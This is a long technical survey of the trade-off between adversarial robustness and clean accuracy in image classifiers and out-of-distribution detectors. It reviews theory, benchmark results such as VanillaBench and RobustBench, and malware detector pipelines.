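In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested both attacks on detectors for small pictures in ten classes, allowing brightness changes of up to 8 of 255 steps. When they disguised unfamiliar pictures, the standard detector based on softmax confidence ranked a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random valid one only 3.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It usually rated the disguised pictures as more familiar than real members of the known classes. The other undefended detectors scored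 between 3% and 18%.

Their defence, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the picture and uses the median score and how much the scores vary. More noise makes the result harder to manipulate but also hides real differences between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. For one version of the detector, the chance of ranking a pair correctly was:

| Noise level | No attack | Disguised unfamiliar pictures |
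|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

The first increase in noise lowers performance on ordinary data by only 1.6 points and raises it under attack by 25. But no setting does much better than guessing against this attack, and the highest noise level makes the detector nearly useless even without an attack. At the researchers' preferred noise level of 0.1, the best version of ROSS reached 58.8% under attack.

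These figures may still be too high, because the attack targeted the underlying score and not ROSS itself. At a smaller limit on brightness changes, an attack designed for ROSS was weaker than the standard one, so a better adaptive attack probably exists.

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested a different task, detecting familiar pictures that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. TriScore combines three signals on the theory that an attack is unlikely to preserve all of them. Against attacks aimed only at the classifier, it ranked pairs correctly between 62% and 72% of the time, depending on the classifier, and had the highest average among 16 methods on all four classifiers. On ordinary unfamiliar pictures it averaged 82.7%, and seven other methods did better. The best of them, CADRef, averaged 87.1% on those pictures but lost 28 points under attack, compared with 17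 for TriScore.

TriScore was not robust against an attacker who knew about it and designed pictures to evade it. Those pictures often also got past several simpler detectors that the attack had not targeted. Gursoy and Mansard therefore claim robustness only against attackers who ignore the detector.

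## Why robustness can cost accuracy

Several of the defences described so far, such as adversarial training for Google's file-type model, made a system perform worse on ordinary inputs. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in image classifiers that must withstand small changes to every pixel. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 95.29% without adversarial training and 85.49% with it. Whether such a loss can be avoided depends on its cause.

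### Training on the worst changes

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training lowers its worst-case loss instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average of [max over allowed changes d of L(x + d, y)].

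In practice, the developer repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Run a gradient attack on the current model to find, for each picture, the allowed change that raises the loss most. This is the inner search.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels. This is the outer update.

The developer has to attack each batch afresh, because every update changes the model and therefore which changes damage it most.

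Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each step of the attack adds another forward and backward pass, so an update with a ten-step attack needs eleven pairs of passes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training usually takes more than ten times as long. A one-step attack would save most of this time but often misses the most damaging change to the input.

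If the inner search always found the worst allowed change, a low training loss would prove that no allowed attack works on the training pictures. The search isn't guaranteed to find that change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the peaks had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better, but they could not exclude rare, higher peaks.

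Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training examples are few, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat and so serves as extra training data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found this benefit with small training sets, especially of handwritten digits. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate than the standard ones.

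### One strong feature and many weak ones

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean η × y and standard deviation 1.

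Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is about 99.9% accurate, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

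If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can shift each weak feature by that amount away from the correct label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03 × y, so it points to the wrong label as reliably as it used to point to the right one, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under this attack |
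|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The most accurate way to combine the features is to weight each one by how much evidence it provides. On a typical input, the weak features together provide about six times as much evidence as the strong one, so they usually determine the answer. An attacker who reverses the weak features therefore reverses the answer too.

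Other classifiers might do better, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for all of them. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p).

When p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 76%. At 99% clean accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 99.9% it is 1.9%.

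This is because attacked inputs look the same as some ordinary ones. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the strong feature is right on 95% of inputs, but the attacker has reversed the weak ones. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the ordinary conflicts, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and is now wrong. It can be right on at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19%. Making some of its permitted mistakes on other ordinary inputs instead would improve its accuracy under attack by less.

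A larger model cannot raise this limit, and neither can more data, because the limit applies even when the classifier's designer knows the exact distribution. The limit depends on p being less than 1, since a strong feature that was always right would give perfect accuracy and robustness together. It also depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker could shift each weak feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still give the right answer 97.7% of the time.

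In this task, an adversarially trained classifier loses accuracy because it doesn't use the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a common type of linear classifier, with weak features slightly stronger than those above. Standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both. They saw something similar with linear classifiers on real handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, and the adversarially trained one gave them none. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by removing the weakly related pixels. Putting these pixels back made the classifier more accurate and less robust.

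### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Zhang and colleagues developed a method, TRADES, that lets a designer choose a point on this trade-off. They start from a simple identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. For example, a classifier that averages the weak features has a clean error of about 0.1% and a boundary error of about 99.7%.

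Training then minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β × [max over allowed changes d of L(f(x + d), f(x))],

where f(x) is the model's output for picture x. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an attacker can move the output away from its value on the unaltered picture, whether or not that value was correct. Because the second term does not involve the label y, a designer can also compute it on unlabelled pictures, which are much cheaper to collect.

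If the designer sets β near zero, the result is an ordinary classifier. If β is very large, the best strategy is to give every input the same answer, which no attacker can change. Such a classifier is perfectly robust if robustness means only that predictions stay the same, but its robust accuracy on two equally common classes is 50%. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that researchers who use different definitions of robustness can appear to contradict each other when they do not.

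On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5, so the loss of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained was almost four times as large. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

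The identity allows boundary error to fall without clean error rising. If the classes are far enough apart, a boundary could run between them out of the attacker's reach, and both errors could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which both cannot be zero. The inputs lie on a line, and their labels alternate in strips no wider than the attacker's reach. The most accurate classifier is right on every ordinary input and wrong on every attacked one, while a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right on half of the inputs, attacked or not. Whether photographs are arranged like this is an empirical question.

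### Measuring the distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture | Smallest distance between training pictures | Usual limit on the attacker |
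|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet and the Street View House Numbers dataset, the smallest distance between images of different classes is in every case more than twice the usual limit on how much an attacker can change an image.

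Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. Suppose every possible cat picture is at least 0.212 from every possible dog picture. A cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from the dogs. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from the dogs, so the answer is still "cat". They concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

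Some of their experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.51% of test pictures, so most of its robustness did not carry over to new data. The researchers then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. This raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model for house numbers from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. A better training method can therefore improve both at once, at least from that starting point. The model was still less accurate than a standard one, which reached 96.66%.

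The distances are weaker evidence than they appear, because they describe samples and the proof requires separation between all possible pictures. No classifier for the task with 10,000 weak features is both accurate and robust, yet data from that task would pass the same test far more easily than any of the four image datasets. In a sample of 50,000 examples, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because there are so many features. That is over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06.

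Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that nearly identical pictures from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But the limit for the weak-feature task depends on whether an attacker can make one class statistically indistinguishable from the other, not on whether any sample contains nearly identical examples from different classes.

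Human vision is probably better evidence that a robust classifier exists, since people recognise most of these pictures and do not notice the attacker's changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the fragile features that machines use. If so, human vision proves that a robust classifier can be quite accurate, but not that it can match the best standard model.

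### A classifier that exists but cannot be learned

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it. The proof by Yang and colleagues constructs its classifier from every possible member of each class, but a real learner has only samples. The measured distances guarantee that a new cat picture is not very close to any dog in the training set, but the nearest cat in the training set may be further away than the nearest dog.

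*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this for a task in which each input has many large features and one tiny one. Each large feature is +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed table assigns a label to every combination of them. The tiny feature has the same sign as the label.

Suppose the learner gets 50,000 training examples. The construction then uses 22 large features, which have 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations.

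- A perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. It rounds each large feature to +1 or −1, which undoes the attack, and looks up the label in the table.
- An accurate classifier is trivial to learn, because the sign of the tiny feature is always correct.
- No learning algorithm can find a robust one. An attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, which leaves the learner with the table, and the training data cover at most 1.2% of it. If the table was filled in at random, the learner has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%.

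Two inputs with different labels always differ by 2 in at least one large feature, so the classes are separated enough for the proof by Yang and colleagues to apply. This separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that a learner can find it from a realistic amount of data. The number of examples needed to fill in the table grows exponentially with the number of features.

The theorem assumes random labels, which makes its problem much harder than classifying real pictures. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the pictures into 3,072 components, ordered by how much they vary from one picture to the next. The first 16 resemble the large features and account for about 72% of the variation, while the last 2,560 resemble the tiny one and account for only about 2%. A standard network trained on the last 2,560 components alone classified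 about 85% of test pictures correctly. Trained on the first 16 alone, it classified over 99% of its training pictures correctly but only about 43% of test pictures. With both groups combined and the components between them left out, a standard network reached 86% accuracy, while a network trained for robustness reached 35% robust accuracy.

This result supports both the weak-feature and the data-shortage explanations. CIFAR-10 contains faint patterns that are very useful for classification but can be erased by a small change. It also contains strong patterns that are hard to learn from 50,000 images. The experiment does not show how well a robust classifier could do with unlimited images.

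### Why robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many more examples a robust classifier needs for a simple model of the data. The two classes have average patterns across d features that are exact opposites, and each example is its class's pattern plus random noise. With a suitable amount of noise, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that is robust to attacks of a fixed size requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning algorithm.

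A calculation with 10,000 features shows why. Suppose each feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.5. The learner reverses the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
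|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 29% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 99% |

When the model is trained on one example, every weight contains a large random error. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel, because the noise in a new input is unrelated to the noise in the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can make the errors add up instead. The attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the errors make that sum four times as large. Averaging more examples shrinks the errors, so in this case robustness requires more data but does not reduce accuracy.

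In tests on real pictures, Schmidt and colleagues needed significantly more training data to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. When they trained on pictures of house numbers, of which they had over 600,000, accuracy without an attack levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

### With unlimited data

Two papers from October 2026 examine how much of the trade-off remains when data are unlimited. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Adversarial training usually has to be repeated for every task, and Kumano asked whether a model trained this way once could stay robust on new tasks.

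On a family of tasks with normally distributed data, adversarial training can bring a simplified kind of transformer as close as desired to the best robust accuracy any classifier could achieve, given enough training tasks and enough examples in the prompt. But it can still reduce accuracy on clean inputs, even with unlimited training tasks and examples.

The formula for the best robust classifier shows where the loss comes from. If the features are independent, and feature i has mean μᵢ (times the label) and variance λᵢ, its weight should be

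μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the size of the attack. Without an attacker, a feature with a small mean can still get a large weight if it varies very little. As τ grows, variance matters less, and the weights depend mostly on the means.

In a simple example with two features, the first has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The attacker can move the input by a total distance of up to 0.5. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature 15 times the weight of the first. Its clean accuracy is 99.98% and its robust accuracy is 29%. The best robust classifier gives the second feature slightly less weight than the first. Its clean accuracy is 98.6% and its robust accuracy is 94.5%. More data would not close the 1.4-point gap in clean accuracy, because both classifiers already use the exact means and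 variances. If all the variances were equal, the two classifiers' weights would differ only by a common factor, so a single classifier would be best for both purposes.

Kumano's theory covers only tasks with the same means and variances in different orientations, so it does not establish how large the effect would be in a commercial language model. In small experiments on three sets of photographs, with more realistic transformers, adversarial training also raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

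Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give a more encouraging result for small attacks. They allow the classifier's boundary to take any shape and compare the best boundary under attack with the best boundary on ordinary data. If the boundary for ordinary data is smooth, the distance between the two is at most a constant times ε, the size of the allowed change. If it has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. With a constant of 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 for a smooth boundary and 0.1 for one with corners.

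These bounds concern the position of the boundary, not the error rate. A small shift causes more errors where data are dense than where they are sparse. The constants also depend on the distribution and typically grow with the number of features, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for photographs. The result is compatible with the limit proved by Tsipras and colleagues. That limit applies only once the attacker can change each weak feature by 2η, whereas Morris and colleagues describe what happens as the attack becomes very small while the distribution stays the same.

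The result also extends to finite samples, but the number of examples required grows as 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of features. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constant factors.

### Telling the sources of the loss apart

A robust model can lose accuracy for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Source of the loss | What would remove it |
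|---|---|
| The data distribution: the most accurate classifier relies on features an attacker can reverse | Only a weaker attacker or different inputs, such as a second sensor |
| Too few samples | More data |
| Too simple a class of models | A larger or more flexible model |
| The training method | A better method, with the same data and model |

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, made the case for the third source. For one classification task, Nakkiran proved that as a linear classifier's clean error approaches zero, its robust error must approach 100%, and proposed that the fault lies with models that are too simple. (Morris and colleagues describe the limit proved by Tsipras and colleagues as another result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier.)

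Schmidt and colleagues give an example where a slightly more complex model removes the problem. Every feature is +1 or −1 and has, say, a 60% chance of matching its class's pattern. On average, each feature then moves a linear classifier's score by 0.2 in the right direction. An attacker who can change each feature by more than 0.3 can outweigh this, so no linear classifier is robust to such an attack. But a classifier that first rounds each feature back to +1 or −1 withstands any change smaller than 1, and it can learn from a single example. On images of handwritten digits, which are almost pure black and white, adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

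Larger networks do help. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures, because its boundary has to avoid a whole region around each picture, not just a point. Earlier theoretical work on the law of robustness, described in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Under this law, for data spread across all d dimensions, a model whose output changes only gradually needs more than about n × d parameters to fit n examples. For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million.

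But a lack of capacity probably does not limit robustness on CIFAR-10 today. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose design limits how fast the output can change, and these could already fit the training images robustly. They also built a single design that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% provable robust accuracy with another, so neither the network's size nor its design kept it from doing well at each task separately.

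The improvement from dropout suggests that training methods account for part of the lost accuracy. Adversarial training also tends to overfit. According to More and colleagues, continuing it can lower the loss on attacked training images while performance on attacked test images gets worse. The effects of a poor method are hard to separate from those of too little data, because a better method often learns more from the same examples.

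The distribution and the shortage of samples are the hardest sources to separate, because nobody can train on unlimited photographs. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data added about 5 points of provable robust accuracy. If that continued, going from 61.7% to 90% would take about six doublings, or roughly three million pictures, and probably more, because they expect the gains to shrink at higher accuracies. Clean accuracy would be more informative for separating the two sources. If the robust model caught up with a standard model trained on the same pictures, the loss would have come from a shortage of data. If a gap remained however many pictures the developers added, even with larger models and better training, the distribution would be the likely cause.

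## How much accuracy robust classifiers lose

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but rarely the accuracy of a comparable standard model. A reader who learns that a robust model classifies 84% of ordinary pictures correctly can't tell whether making it robust lowered that accuracy by 2 points or 15. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the loss for 186 models. The loss was usually large, but its size depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison.

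### The VanillaBench results

The models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist attacks, which tests them with AutoAttack. Bunzel took each model's clean accuracy and subtracted the accuracy of several standard models from it. The average results in the four test settings were:

| Pictures and limit on the attacker | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points behind the best standard model | Points behind a matched standard model |
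|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A matched model has the same architecture as the robust one, or a similar architecture if nobody has published an accuracy for the same one.

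The second setting limits the straight-line distance between the original picture and the altered one to 0.5. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR picture by 8/255 moves it about 1.7, so the 0.5 limit is much tighter. This probably explains why models in that setting lose the least accuracy.

The most robust models also lose accuracy. The top ten in each setting trail the best standard model by 5.7 to 21.2 points on average. In the first setting, the most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The robust model therefore misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary pictures, about 13 times the standard model's 0.5%.

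### How the comparison changes the answer

WideResNet-28-10 is a network that many researchers use for CIFAR-10. The most robust version of it on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 92.16%, and its loss could be any of these:

| Standard model used for comparison | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed on RobustBench | 94.78% | 2.6 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed in VanillaBench | 96.0% | 3.8 points |
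| Median model on a general CIFAR-10 leaderboard | 98.9% | 6.7 points |
| Best model on that leaderboard | 99.5% | 7.3 points |

A company choosing between products should care most about how a robust model compares with the best standard model it could use instead. A researcher who wants to know how much adversarial training reduces accuracy needs a standard model with the same architecture. The median accuracy on a leaderboard is harder to interpret because it depends on which models people submitted. Accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard that Bunzel used ranges from 38.1% to 91.0%, and some of the weakest models learned from only one or a few examples. On average, robust ImageNet models are 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best entry and 9.5 points less accurate than the median.

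Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best standard model available the year it was published. This hardly changed the averages, because standard models had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019. Robust models have been catching up on ImageNet, where their average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

Differences in training data affect all these comparisons. One leading robust model used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set, and RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data. The matched standard models generally come from older work that did not use such data. They might be more accurate if trained on the same images, and the matched comparison would then understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses.

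On ImageNet, by contrast, the comparison with the best standard model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness. That model is CoCa, whose developers trained it on billions of pictures, so part of the 17.9-point gap reflects its larger training set. Bunzel tried excluding standard models trained on extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same on all three datasets. Since this didn't exclude CoCa, the label that marks extra data is evidently unreliable.

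### Errors and approximations

Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 robust models to a standard model, but 94 of the matches are approximate. Among the exact matches, the robust models lose an average of 7.9 and 4.0 points of accuracy in the two CIFAR-10 settings, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-100 figure changes most, apparently because of a mistake. VanillaBench lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points less accurate than the model it is matched with. That model must therefore have an accuracy of 95.34%, which is what a similar network scores on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest loss reported for CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, also fits a comparison between a 60.86% model and the same 95.34% figure. The 14.0-point average avoids this problem, but it is based on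 only ten models.

Some captions also contradict the tables. One states that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although their average in the tables is 87.5%. Another gives a typical accuracy of 93.58% for the top ten standard ImageNet models, which is higher than that of the best model in the tables. The tables are more credible, since several of their figures can be reproduced from RobustBench.

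Four of the 98 models in the first setting are not robust in practice, because AutoAttack defeated their defences and left them with a robust accuracy below 2%. Removing them raises the average robust accuracy by about two points and barely changes the average clean accuracy. The largest loss in that setting, 54.8 points, is from a small five-layer network designed for formal proofs of robustness, so it is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

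### Models that lose little or nothing

VanillaBench reports three robust models that beat their matched standard models, two on CIFAR-10 (by 0.40 and 0.17 points) and one on ImageNet (by 0.39 points). Both CIFAR-10 results come from the setting with the weaker attacker and compare the robust model with only an approximate match, a network with 95.34% accuracy. WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, more than either robust model, so an exact match would probably remove their lead. The ImageNet comparison uses an exact match, but VanillaBench gives original training recipes priority over improved ones for standard ImageNet models, and a better recipe could easily add 0.39 points.

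Hybrid models offer a more useful exception. They run a standard network and a robust one on the same picture and combine their outputs. One of them, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier hybrid based on "adaptive smoothing" has 95.23% and 68.06%, and it has the smallest loss in the first setting, 4.27 points behind the best standard model. (VanillaBench credits this result to MixedNUTS.)

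Hybrids do even better on CIFAR-100. The top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, while the hybrid MixedNUTS has 83.08% and 41.80%. MixedNUTS gains almost 8 percentage points of clean accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robust accuracy. But a hybrid has to run two networks, and these hybrids also used extra real training data.

### Better results and a corrected record

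The record of 75.28% robust accuracy in VanillaBench is too high. It belongs to MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network that another group had already trained for robustness. The modified network was more robust than the original under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack that worked around the added operation reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel used the AutoAttack figures, whereas RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured. The original network ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

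VanillaBench includes no model published after 2024, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench also date from that year. Better results exist elsewhere. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, applied adversarial training to vision transformers, a newer type of network. For ImageNet, VanillaBench missed a 2024 result by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, who used over a billion training pictures. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second, and the attacker has the same per-pixel limits as before:

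| Pictures | Most robust model in VanillaBench | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.60%, 75.28% (corrected to 73.10%) | 95.76%, 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13%, 44.78% (corrected to 42.25%) | 82.45%, 44.07% |
| ImageNet | 78.80%, 62.12% | 83.9%, 71.0% |

These appear to be the current records. They were measured with AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower them too. The ImageNet model's clean accuracy is 7.1 points below that of the best standard model, compared with a gap of 12.2 points for the one in VanillaBench. Its developers trained it only against attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, but it also resisted two other kinds of attack much better than earlier models did.

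Both groups found that more data improved clean and robust accuracy together. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on only the real CIFAR-10 pictures, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a simpler attack. When 90% of the training mixture was synthetic pictures, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Much of its error therefore came from a shortage of data. It is unclear how much accuracy the transformer still loses by being trained for robustness, because the comparison does not include the same transformer trained in the standard way.

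Wu and colleagues also varied β, the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. Raising it from 3 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and also slightly reduced robust accuracy. Giving up clean accuracy therefore does not always make a classifier more robust.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found another avoidable loss of accuracy. They studied training pictures that a model classified correctly but would misclassify if an attacker made a tenth of the usual change. Training with weaker attacks on these pictures hardly affected the model's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy. A training method based partly on this finding achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than 14 related methods. The tests used smaller networks than the record-holding models, so the gain might not carry over to the best models.

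### The ceiling predicted in 2024

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, developed the model that ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. They also tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the formula

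loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains.

The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The group's best model had used a little over 10²¹ operations.

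The researchers then ran a small study in which people classified altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also score about 90% on attacked pictures. The attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. For instance, people no longer agreed that one picture of a horse showed a horse. To reach 100% robust accuracy, a classifier would have to give the original label even where people see something else.

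This finding weakens the case that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues argued that the classes are too far apart for an attacker to turn one into another, but people's answers suggest this isn't true of every picture.

The predicted ceiling is less certain than the problem with the labels, because it is extrapolated from WideResNets with a robust accuracy of at most about 74%. Wu and colleagues have since done slightly better with a transformer trained on fewer, less realistic synthetic images, so a curve fitted to one type of network may not hold for another. But the record has risen by only about 1.3 points, which fits the prediction that progress would be slow. Replacing WideResNets will not solve the problem with the labels, because that problem comes from the test.

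### Robustness and speed in malware detection

The designer of a malware detector also has to consider how long each file takes to check. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, compared 37 detectors for Windows programs, each with three stages:

1. A list of signatures identifies known malware, and a second list identifies known harmless programs.
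2. A model examines the file without running it and estimates the probability that it is malware.
3. An emulator runs the program, and another model examines its behaviour.

The standard detector emulates every unfamiliar file that the second stage does not block. The other 36 detectors save time by also letting the second stage accept files. They accept a file if the second stage's estimate is below a cut-off δ, block it if the estimate is above 1 − δ, and emulate it otherwise. The researchers tested three variants with 12 values of δ each, from 0.01% to 3.7%. Two of the variants also reduced training by leaving out files that an earlier stage could handle.

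All the detectors were set to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless files. The detector that took the least compute to train caught about 96% of ordinary malware, even though its behaviour model was trained on only 3,373 emulation reports instead of 67,611. The standard detector took over 100 hours to train and at least 4 seconds to check each file, about ten times as long as most of the others. Checking a million files a day would take about 46 computers with the standard detector, compared with about 5 for the faster ones.

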